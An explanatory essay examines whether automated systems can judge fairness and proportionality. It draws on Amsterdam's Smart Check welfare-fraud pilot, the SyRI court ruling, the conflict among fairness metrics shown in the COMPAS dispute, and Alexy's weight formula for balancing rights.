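# Can automated systems determine fairness and proportionality in decisions?

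## What do fairness, proportionality and public impact ask of a decision-maker?

Banks, employers and public bodies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and whom an inspector visits. A decision is automated if it takes effect without a human judging the case. In decision support, the software gives a score, summary or recommendation to a person who decides. Either way, the organisation owes the people concerned a decision that is fair, does no more harm than its purpose justifies, and has effects on the public that the organisation can defend. Lawyers and philosophers worked out these demands with human officials in mind. Whether software can meet them, or judge whether others have, depends on what each demand involves.

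Checks on welfare applications are a useful example because Amsterdam disclosed an unusual amount about its attempt to automate part of them. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer a suspicious application to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payment. These details come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. More than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

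In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, software to take over the caseworker's first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that combined 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, into a risk score. The city sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. It had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application deserved investigation, not whether it was fraudulent. This label could cover an honest mistake on a form, and the city admitted that it was open to subjective interpretation.

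The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. In a 2023 pilot, it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than the city had hoped, was no better than caseworkers at identifying cases that warranted investigation, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreign nationals. The city ended the pilot that November and returned the screening to caseworkers.

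### Fairness

An applicant might complain of unfairness in different ways. "Nobody told me why, or let me answer" is a complaint about procedure. "My neighbour's application looked just like mine and you left her alone" is about treating like cases alike. "People like me get most of the mistaken visits" is about how mistakes are distributed. An official who can answer one of these complaints may still have no answer to the others.

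Fair procedure means that the applicant learns the reasons for a decision, can respond, and faces an official with an open mind. The Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), a questionnaire for public bodies that plan to use an algorithm, places the duty to give reasons and the rights of defence under a right to good administration. It also notes that people who cannot see how an algorithm works may never find out that it discriminated against them, which would leave them unable to challenge it in court.

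Treating like cases alike requires a judgement about which cases are alike. A welfare check, for example, may treat applicants differently because of their income or savings, but not because of their nationality. Equal-treatment law settles part of this question by forbidding direct discrimination, such as a rule that mentions race or gender, apart from listed exceptions. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion such as language disadvantages a protected group much more than others, unless the organisation can justify it. Smart Check's designers left out gender, nationality and age, but they knew that some of the remaining 15 facts might correlate with those characteristics and stand in for them.

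Fair distribution concerns who benefits from a system and who bears its errors. Amsterdam considered the harm done by mistaken investigations and decided that this burden should fall evenly across demographic groups. A fairness metric, a statistic that compares how a system treats groups or similar individuals, can express that aim, but there are several competing metrics, and Lighthouse Reports describes the choice among them as one of values and context. Guidance on the measurable part of fairness has since grown. In July 2026, NL Digital Government announced NTA 8047, a Dutch technical agreement with practical steps for managing bias in profiling algorithms.

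Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home. No group or applicant could claim to have been treated worse than another, but the policy still sent inspectors into the homes of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. If the policy was wrong, it was because the visits were excessive, which is a question of proportionality.

### The proportionality test

Courts use the proportionality test to judge whether the state may limit someone's rights. *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities* (De Hert, 2024) gives the standard academic account. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning rationally connected to that aim, and necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well. The importance of the aim must also outweigh the seriousness of the restriction. Courts usually apply the test to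 a rule, a policy or a way of working. For the city, that is its practice of selecting and investigating applicants.

The aim is the easy part to justify. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the government's national Algorithm Register, lists several aims: stopping unjustified payments, keeping residents from running up debts when they later have to repay, and keeping welfare affordable. The Hague District Court's *ECLI NL RBDHA 2020 1878* (2020) concerned SyRI, a national fraud-detection system that linked files from many public bodies and reported people with an apparently raised risk of fraud. Even the organisations that sued the state accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose, and nobody contested the state's figure of 153 million euros for social security fraud.

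Suitability is an empirical question, and the Dutch government says a public body needs a realistic forecast of what the algorithm will achieve compared with the present situation. Amsterdam's pilot provides evidence on this point, and it counts against Smart Check. How much evidence a public body must have in advance is less settled. The Dutch government expects a far more rigorous inquiry where the interference with a right is serious, but the court in the SyRI case did not require the state to prove beforehand that the system worked.

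To judge necessity, the city has to consider alternatives. It could write to the applicant for the missing bank statement before it sends anyone round, check a random sample, or hire more caseworkers. If one of these catches as many wrongful claims with less intrusion, the city should use it. The test is harder to apply when an alternative is much less intrusive but slightly less effective, because the textbook version only compares measures that work equally well. The Dutch assessment offers no firm rule for this case and recommends an open discussion. Evidence about alternatives can also be lacking. The organisations that challenged SyRI argued that stricter proof at the application stage would deal with the real problem, but the court said they had not shown this.

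Even if the city's method works and nothing gentler would do, the decision-maker still has to do the balancing, which means judging whether the money the method saves is worth what it does to the people it investigates. The Dutch assessment states that "hard and objective criteria" for this are not possible and gives a rule of thumb that the more serious the infringement of a right, the weightier the aim must be. Staff grade the infringement red, yellow or green and have to explain the grade, because no grade is objectively correct. Some legal theorists have proposed a formula for balancing.

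*Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) includes a fictional worked example of an algorithm used to combat social security fraud. The algorithm is graded green for the right to an effective legal remedy, provided that applicants can appeal and understand the outcome. It is graded red for indirect discrimination by national origin. There it passes the test of suitability and, with safeguards, necessity, but fails at balancing because the stigma on a protected group outweighs the benefits. The same system can therefore pass for one right and fail for another. The February 2026 revision still presents the questionnaire as an instrument for discussion and decision-making.

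In the Algorithm Register, Amsterdam claimed "better proportionality" for Smart Check because a more accurate model would mean fewer people were examined unnecessarily. The Pulitzer Center article recounts that the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, wrote in March 2022 that the algorithm was "disproportionate", since only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city was comparing the model with its caseworkers, which bears on necessity, while the council was comparing the screening of every applicant with the size of the problem, which bears on balancing. Both could have been right, because a method can burden people less than the one it replaces and still burden them more than its benefits justify.

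De Hert argues that many judgments do not follow the structured sequence, and that scholars tend to dismiss them as badly reasoned. In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court considered necessity and proportionality together, as a search for a "fair balance", and held the legislation unlawful. Secrecy was a major factor. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not conclude that the intrusion into private life was always proportionate. The court also found that there was no independent advance review of whether each project needed all the data it linked.

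### Public impact

Public impact means how a decision or policy affects people, including who gains and who loses. One way to describe it is to add up the effects, as Amsterdam did when it projected that Smart Check would save 2.4 million euros a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

A total doesn't show how effects are distributed. Suppose a city has 10,000 applicants and investigates 250 of them by mistake. If the mistakes are spread evenly, every group faces the same 2.5% risk. If 200 of the 250 live in one district with 1,000 applicants, the risk is 20% there and about half a percent everywhere else. Someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either distribution, but most people would want to know which one applied where they lived.

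Some effects fall on a whole group rather than a single applicant. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the organisations that sued argued that this confirmed a neighbourhood's bad name for everyone in it, including people the system had not reported. Menéndez González and Syrrakos (2024) argue in *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State* that proportionality's focus on individuals can miss harm that builds up across a vulnerable group. It also matters who estimates the impact. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who do not receive benefits systematically overestimate how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers pay them to estimate it realistically.

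### Evidence, recommendation and decision

The role of software in a decision depends on how the organisation uses its output. A program that reports two registered addresses for one applicant supplies evidence, and one that attaches the label "investigate" makes a recommendation. A program that sends the summons or stops the payment without anyone looking at the file makes the decision.

The programs also differ in how they produce their output. A rule-based program applies conditions that people wrote beforehand, such as rejecting any applicant whose savings are above the legal limit. Anyone who has the rules can trace how the program reached a result. A statistical score, like Smart Check's, estimates how likely something is from patterns in past cases. People choose the data and the cut-off, but the weight of each fact is calculated from the data. A language model, which is an AI system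 trained on large amounts of text, can answer a plain question about an application with what reads like a reasoned opinion. An official could ask it in words whether a decision passes the proportionality test and get an argument back, which the other two kinds of program can't provide.

Amsterdam classed Smart Check as advice. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated, and somebody in a different department decided on the benefit. Staff also received training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. "Advice" seems to be the right word for the model's role in the benefit decision. It fits the choice of whom to investigate less well, because during the pilot the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening,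 although staff could still refer an unflagged application themselves. The investigation itself already affects the applicant. The court in the SyRI case reasoned similarly that a risk report significantly affected the private life of the person it named, even though it was not aimed at any legal effect.

### Accountability, and two questions in one

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons, answer challenges, bear consequences and put things right. These duties depend on one another. In the SyRI case, the court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report when they could not learn how the system had produced it. The law did not require the authorities to tell them that the report existed, though it could stay on file for two years. Without reasons, people had little to challenge, and they could not ask for a mistake to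 be corrected if they did not know about it.

Decision-makers can also face consequences for a wrong without the harm being repaired. In the Dutch child care benefits scandal, the authorities used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021, but the resignation did not by itself repay any of the families whom the accusations had put into debt.

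Asking whether an automated system can determine what is fair or proportionate therefore means asking both whether it can reach the right answer and whether it may make the decision. The Amsterdam pilot produced evidence on the first question. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised the second when he questioned whether it is legitimate at all to judge citizens' future behaviour from data on the past. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, had a related worry because the council was "being informed" about Smart Check and never voted on it. Both objections would still apply if the model had outperformed the caseworkers on every measure.

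But Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the system, told the reporters that going back to caseworkers is also a decision, and that their process has its own biases. Nobody disputed the caseworkers' authority to screen applications, but according to the city's own analysis, they had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

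## Can fairness be reduced to a formula?

Amsterdam had to choose a way to count wrong flags before it could conclude that its caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more often, and there are many ways to count them. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have proposed 109 fairness metrics, with more than 20 in wide use. Three of them are enough to show why a city can't adopt them all.

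### Three metrics

Imagine that a city's software selects some benefit applicants for investigation, and that the city later learns who really had broken the rules.

The city has *equal selection rates* if it selects the same share of every group, say 10% of men and 10% of women. Researchers also call this statistical parity or demographic parity. An auditor can check it without knowing who broke the rules, but this also means the city could pass by choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women.

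The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the software selects for investigation. If women and men have *equal false positive rates*, an innocent woman is as likely to be selected as an innocent man.

*Equal precision*, or predictive parity, means that among the people the software flags, the same share of each group broke the rules. Suppose that 60% of flagged Dutch applicants had broken the rules but only 40% of flagged foreign applicants had. An investigator who treated every flag alike would then be pursuing the foreign applicants on weaker evidence.

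### Why they conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied these quantities together in one equation, where p is the base rate, the share of the group that really broke the rules:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of true cases caught

The proof starts with a group of N applicants, of whom pN are true cases. If the software catches a share c of the true cases, it selects cpN of them. At 50% precision it also selects one blameless person for each true case, at 25% it selects three, and in general it selects (1 − precision)/precision. Multiplying this ratio by cpN gives the number of blameless people selected. Dividing that number by (1 − p)N, the number of blameless people in the group, cancels N and leaves the equation. The proof doesn't depend on how the applicants were selected, so it holds for caseworkers as well as software.

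Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have different base rates. The software is equally precise in both groups and catches the same share of true cases in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| True cases caught (60%) | 120 | 60 |
| People selected (precision 50%) | 240 | 120 |
| Blameless people selected | 120 | 60 |
| Blameless people in the group | 800 | 900 |
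| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

A blameless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B. The city can try to close this gap, but each fix makes something else worse. If it lowers group A's false positive rate to 6.7% and keeps precision at 50%, it can select only about 53 blameless people and 53 true cases there, so it catches 27% of the group's true cases instead of 60%. It can't raise group B's false positive rate to 15% at the same precision, because that would require 135 true cases and the group has only 100. If it let precision fall in group B and still caught 60 true cases there, 135 of the 195 people it selected would be blameless.

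Equal selection rates don't solve the problem either. Suppose the city selects 240 people in each group. Even if the 240 in group B included all 100 of its true cases, the other 140 would be blameless, and the group's false positive rate would be 15.6%. The city would catch all the true cases in group B and 60% in the other group, and precision would also differ.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the software makes no mistakes. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for risk scores at about the same time. They began with calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same share of true cases in every group. If 30% of the men with a given score are true cases, so are 30% of the women with that score. They showed that, with the same two exceptions, a calibrated score can't have equal averages across groups both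 among blameless people and among true cases. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) still states both results in that form.

### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to an argument about COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe developed to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that COMPAS had equal precision for both groups, and other researchers replied that it was calibrated.

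Chouldechova checked both sides' claims against data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found them accurate. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its precision was equal for Black and white defendants at the cut-offs that mattered, but its error rates differed at every cut-off. Within two years, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Those base rates alone make p/(1 − p) about 1.6 times as large for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which widened the gap further.

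She also calculated that, to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants at the same precision, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group.

Her reason was the harm that errors cause. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average extra burden on blameless people in one group is that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. Suppose each investigation in the two-group example delays payment by 30 days. Blameless applicants then wait an average of 4.5 days in group A and two days in group B, even though precision is the same for both groups.

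The base rates are open to doubt. Chouldechova pointed out that the data record only the reoffending that authorities learned about, and that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest figures she had. If police catch offenders from one group more readily, part of the measured gap in base rates comes from differences in policing. A welfare office has the same problem when it detects wrongdoing only among the people it chose to investigate.

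The equation applies to newer machine learning methods as well as to COMPAS. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind and can shrink the gaps between groups, but if the groups' base rates differ, only a perfect model is sure to close them.

### How close can a system get?

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations would insist on. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much becomes possible if a city accepts small differences between groups in false positive rates, missed cases and overall accuracy. With a tolerance t and a gap d between the groups' base rates, the workable share of all possible pairs of error rates is exactly 4t/d − 4t²/d². If the base rates differ by 20 percentage points, 75% of the pairs are workable with a tolerance of five points and 19% with a tolerance of one point.

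They found no such formula when they replaced accuracy with precision, so they counted solutions by computer. With a tolerance of five points, they still found many solutions as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they describe base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points as common. Other researchers have reached similar results with other methods. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's output to come close to meeting three conflicting metrics with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* also cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the conflict was smaller in practice than the theorems imply.

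These results are good news for some uses, but I would be cautious about applying them to welfare fraud. Solutions were most common when base rates were near 50%, and Amsterdam's Participation Council put fraud at around 3% of applications. In one test on real data, Bell and colleagues tried to predict results in a Ukrainian language exam, where the outcome applied to 4.3% of girls and 10.7% of boys. They found no solution, although the two rates differed by only about six points. Their test was also easier than a city's task would be, because it used the known outcomes to search for a list of people that would satisfy the metrics. Finding a list this way shows that one exists, but not that a city could find it from application forms.

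When errors are rare, a tolerance set in percentage points can allow one group's error rate to be much higher than another's in relative terms. Suppose the city in the two-group example catches 90 of the 200 cases in group A at 50% precision, and 50 of the 100 cases in group B at 45% precision. It selects 90 blameless people in A and 61 in B, so the false positive rates are 11.3% and 6.8%. All three gaps are now within five points, but a blameless person in group A is about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as one in group B. According to Luo and colleagues, some experts limit the ratio, requiring one group's rate to be at least 80% of the other's, and some limit the difference, accepting up to 10%.

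Better engineering doesn't remove the choice. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that the best achievable trade-offs between an organisation's goal and fairness to groups depend on the population, the value given to each outcome and the chosen measure of fairness, but not on the technical design. The best rules apply a different cut-off to each group. For some measures, the best rule even selects people with lower probabilities over people with higher ones. In a fraud check, that would mean investigating the less suspicious applicants in a group to equalise the statistics between groups. Those applicants would have good reason to complain that more suspicious people in their group had been left alone.

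### Do the metrics measure fairness?

Some philosophers think the conflict matters less than it seems because most of the metrics don't measure fairness. Long (2020) objected in *Fairness in machine learning* that people who speak of a trade-off assume both sides of it capture something important, and he argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

One reason for doubt is that a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose that 1,000 people with spotless applications join group A and the software selects none of them. The group now has 1,800 blameless members, and the software still selects 120 of them, so the false positive rate falls from 15% to 6.7%. This equals group B's rate, although the software treats nobody any better than before.

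Brian Hedden goes further. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises his position as being that a prediction can be fair without meeting most of the statistical criteria in use. Hedden imagines people in two rooms who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor calls heads whenever the label is above 50%. If three quarters of the coins in the first room are labelled 90% and the rest 10%, while the second room has equal numbers of 60% and 40% coins, the predictor calls heads for 75% of the coins in the first room and 50% in the second. On average, it wrongly calls heads for 25% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second. Its precision also differs, at 90% and 60%. Yet it applies one rule to everybody and uses the best information there could be, so it is hard to say what anyone has to complain about. The predictions do satisfy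 calibration, because a label of 60% would mean the same in either room.

Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi reply that a coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a person's risk score is usually based on what other, similar people did. An applicant can therefore object to being judged by the conduct of strangers, an objection the holder of a coin can't make. This seems right to me about Smart Check, which learned from past investigations of other people. Hedden's example therefore doesn't show that such a system is fair, but this objection doesn't settle which metric a city should use instead.

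Calibration has weaknesses too, since a score can be calibrated for women and for migrants but not for migrant women. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, and unlike calibration, it is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. This removes one conflict between fairness criteria, but someone still has to argue that Spanning is what fairness requires.

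### Why equality law resists a formula

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that a city can't get its fairness metric from EU non-discrimination law. When someone claims indirect discrimination, judges decide, case by case, who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality".

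Each of those decisions affects the result of a calculation. If Smart Check mistakenly flags a mother with a foreign passport, a court could compare foreign applicants with Dutch ones, women with men, or foreign mothers with everyone else, and a gap might appear in only some of these comparisons. The court would also have to decide whether a gap of a given size matters as much for a request for paperwork as for an unannounced home visit. EU law sets no fixed percentage at which a difference becomes unlawful. Wachter and colleagues see this flexibility as deliberate and valuable, since the seriousness of a disparity depends partly on a country's history of injustice.

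"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" warns that flexible law can favour an organisation that picks whichever metric makes it look best. It also points out that people often notice discrimination by humans because something feels wrong, and that an algorithm gives them no such signal. It therefore proposes that courts start from a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave its interpretation to judges. A developer who builds a metric and a threshold into the code in effect takes that interpretation away from the court.

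Courts might settle on standard thresholds, and part of the test could then be automated, so the argument is strongest as a description of the law as it stood in 2020. More recent work also supports it. In 2026, Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology examined fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports her conclusion that they can measure how many more men than women a hiring algorithm selects, but can't determine whether there is a good reason for the difference or what it means for the women who lose out. She is also sceptical of forcing the numbers to match, because there are countless ways to select equal numbers of men and women, and many of them have nothing to do with the reasons for wanting equality.

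### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of the whole system in which an organisation uses an algorithm, including the officials, their powers, the appeals process and the society around them. An algorithm has statistical properties, but he thinks that calling it fair or unfair, as the debate has done, is a category error.

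He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, and defendants would still have struggled to challenge their scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, about how a person fares relative to others, from non-comparative ones. All the metrics above deal with comparative complaints. Amsterdam's old policy of visiting every applicant at home, for example, would have passed the tests of equal selection rates and equal false positive rates.

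Narayanan also describes how attention to bias can protect a bad product. A hiring tool that rates men and women equally badly passes a bias audit. Vendors advertise these audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its software predicts job performance at all. One video tool gave a candidate much higher scores after testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same recording.

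His other argument is that the choice of goals tends to fall to whoever builds the model, because an algorithm's goals must be spelled out in advance and officials usually discover what they value by comparing actual policies. He thinks no definition of fairness can determine how much of a disparity to correct when it reflects a long history of inequality, and that this is a question for democratic politics.

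He accepts metrics as diagnostics that may help people notice a problem in the wider system, but he thinks they should never become constraints for a model to satisfy. He also grants that campaigns against biased algorithms have had successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener. I think his title overstates the category error, because a metric can describe a whole process, not just an algorithm. Amsterdam counted wrong flags the same way for its caseworkers and its software, and the results for the caseworkers were at least as uncomfortable as those for the software.

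### Smart Check, step by step

Amsterdam took more precautions than most. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores are easier to explain. The designers also tried to avoid using data, such as postcodes, that can indicate ethnicity. Deloitte, a consulting firm, and the city's data protection bodies approved the project.

Officials first presented the plan to the 15 members of the Participation Council in autumn 2021. The council's criticism led the city to drop age from the model and reduce the number of facts it used, but the council objected to the experiment itself. After six months it stopped taking part and wrote that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". The city continued the project anyway.

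To test for bias, the city had to choose a metric. It chose what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. This is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides by only the blameless people in the group. The city chose this metric because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It rejected comparing precision because it considered that too narrowly focused on efficiency.

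The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model show how much depended on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
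| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when measured by the city's metric, and 1.7 times as likely under the false positive rate. Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage under precision, because flags on them were more often mistakes.

The base rates, calculated from the same table, are about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had brought its own metric to 15% in both groups at those base rates, applicants who did not warrant investigation would still have faced different risks of a wrong flag, 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. The city's definition of an equal burden therefore allowed unequal risks for these applicants. The base rates also partly reflect human judgement, because staff had decided which applications "deserved" investigation.

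The city tried this version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern. The model's bias may come from its training data, because a model that learns from past investigations can also learn the investigators' mistakes.

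The team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among cases that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the examples the model learned from. In the next test, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags. The Pulitzer Center article adds that internal testing showed a 20% improvement in accuracy, and the team took the results as grounds to go ahead.

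The correction substantially widened both the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports describes this as a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That claim is stronger than what Chouldechova proved. Her equation rules out equality on every metric at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. The digital rights adviser Hans de Zwart worried that a model corrected for migrants as a whole might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

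The live pilot followed in 2023, running from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model's bias had reversed, both between men and women and between Dutch nationals and foreigners. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

The model also flagged too many people, probably because its cut-off was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have fixed this. Nobody has explained why the model's bias changed direction.

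Chance may have played some part in it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare single figures raise false alarms about small groups and miss real differences in large ones, and should use statistical tests instead. Suppose half of the pilot's nearly 1,600 applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. Random variation could easily produce that 22% relative difference in a sample of this size. If the actual shares were both twice as high, the difference would be much harder to attribute to chance.

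It is also unclear how directly the city could compare the model with its staff. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each pilot application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human results for the same applications.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. The city later estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

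### What the city measured and what it chose

Measurement in Amsterdam exposed a bias against foreign nationals before the model was used on real cases, revealed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had tried to correct, and showed that a fix that worked in testing had failed in use. A city that relied on good intentions would have missed these problems. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

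But before they could measure anything, people had to decide what counted as an application worth investigating, which groups to compare, which errors to count and where to set the cut-off. The choice of groups was as important as the choice of metric. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and a city spokesperson replied that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The data could show that gap once somebody looked for it, but not whether the city ought to protect parents as a group.

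Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to make the fairness choices that experts usually make, using a credit-rating example. The participants wanted to protect many characteristics beyond those in equality law, chose different fairness metrics for different characteristics and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own metric. The study is too small to show what the public wants, but it suggests that the people a system judges would not necessarily make the same choices as experts.

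The last decision was whether to keep testing the model on people who needed welfare, and those involved disagreed about it even though they did not dispute the figures. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Groot Wassink thought he would have struggled to defend a pilot with such a bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the risk of a discriminatory system was one of the reasons her group had never wanted the pilot.

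## Can proportionality be calculated?

De Koning and Groot Wassink disagreed about whether a better way of selecting applicants was worth the risk of discriminating against some of them in the meantime. That question belongs to balancing, the last step of the proportionality test.

The steps before balancing are easier to calculate because they depend mostly on facts. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy illustrates them with two decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One law required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting examination. The court held that this was unsuitable because the examination did nothing to promote proper falconry. Another rule banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses so that shoppers wouldn't mistake them for chocolate. The court held the ban unnecessary because a label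 would have protected shoppers just as well. In both cases the state could have dropped the restriction and still achieved its aim just as well. With good enough data, a city could similarly check whether home visits catch any more wrongful claims than letters do.

Balancing is needed when every option leaves someone worse off. A city may miss some wrongful claims if it stops home visits, but keeping them means sending inspectors to people who have done nothing wrong. Data can show how large both effects are, but the city still has to decide which matters more.

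### The weight formula

Alexy's rule for this step, the law of balancing, is that the more a measure damages one right or interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy (2012), in *The Construction of Constitutional Rights*, expresses the rule as a fraction:

weight of the right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The first bracket concerns the right that the measure restricts, and the second concerns the aim it serves. I₁ is the intensity of the interference with the right, and I₂ is the importance of achieving the aim in this case. W₁ and W₂ are abstract weights, meaning how much the right and the aim matter in general. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the evidence that the measure will harm the right and serve the aim. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the state may go ahead. Alexy grades intensity and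 importance as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).

One of his examples is a German rule that tobacco producers must print health warnings on their products. The Constitutional Court regarded this as a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, and the health risks of smoking as high. If the abstract weights and the evidence are equal on both sides, they cancel out and leave 1/4, so the state may require the warnings.

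A judge who thought the warnings hurt producers more and prevented less smoking might grade both sides as moderate. The fraction would then be 2/2, or 1, which Alexy calls a stalemate, and the legislature could decide either way. A complete ban on tobacco also produces a stalemate, because Alexy grades both the interference and the health risks as serious, which gives 4/4. By his own grades, balancing would allow a state either to ban tobacco or to leave it on sale.

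The grades also decided a harder case. The satirical magazine Titanic called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him 12,000 Deutschmarks. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression. It found that "born murderer" had done the officer moderate harm at most, because the magazine had plainly been joking, so the fraction was 4/2 and the magazine won on that point. It found "cripple" humiliating and the harm serious, so the fraction was 4/4 and the damages for that word stood. Both fractions are trivial to calculate, but it was difficult to judge how much it harms a disabled man to be called a "cripple" in a magazine, and the court relied on how people understand the word today.

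Alexy says the numbers stand for statements such as "the interference is serious", which someone has to justify by argument. He also thinks the scale has to stay crude. A court could divide the three grades into nine, but if it divided them again, nobody would understand the labels, and people can't justify a grade they don't understand. He rules out a continuous scale from 0 to 1 for constitutional law.

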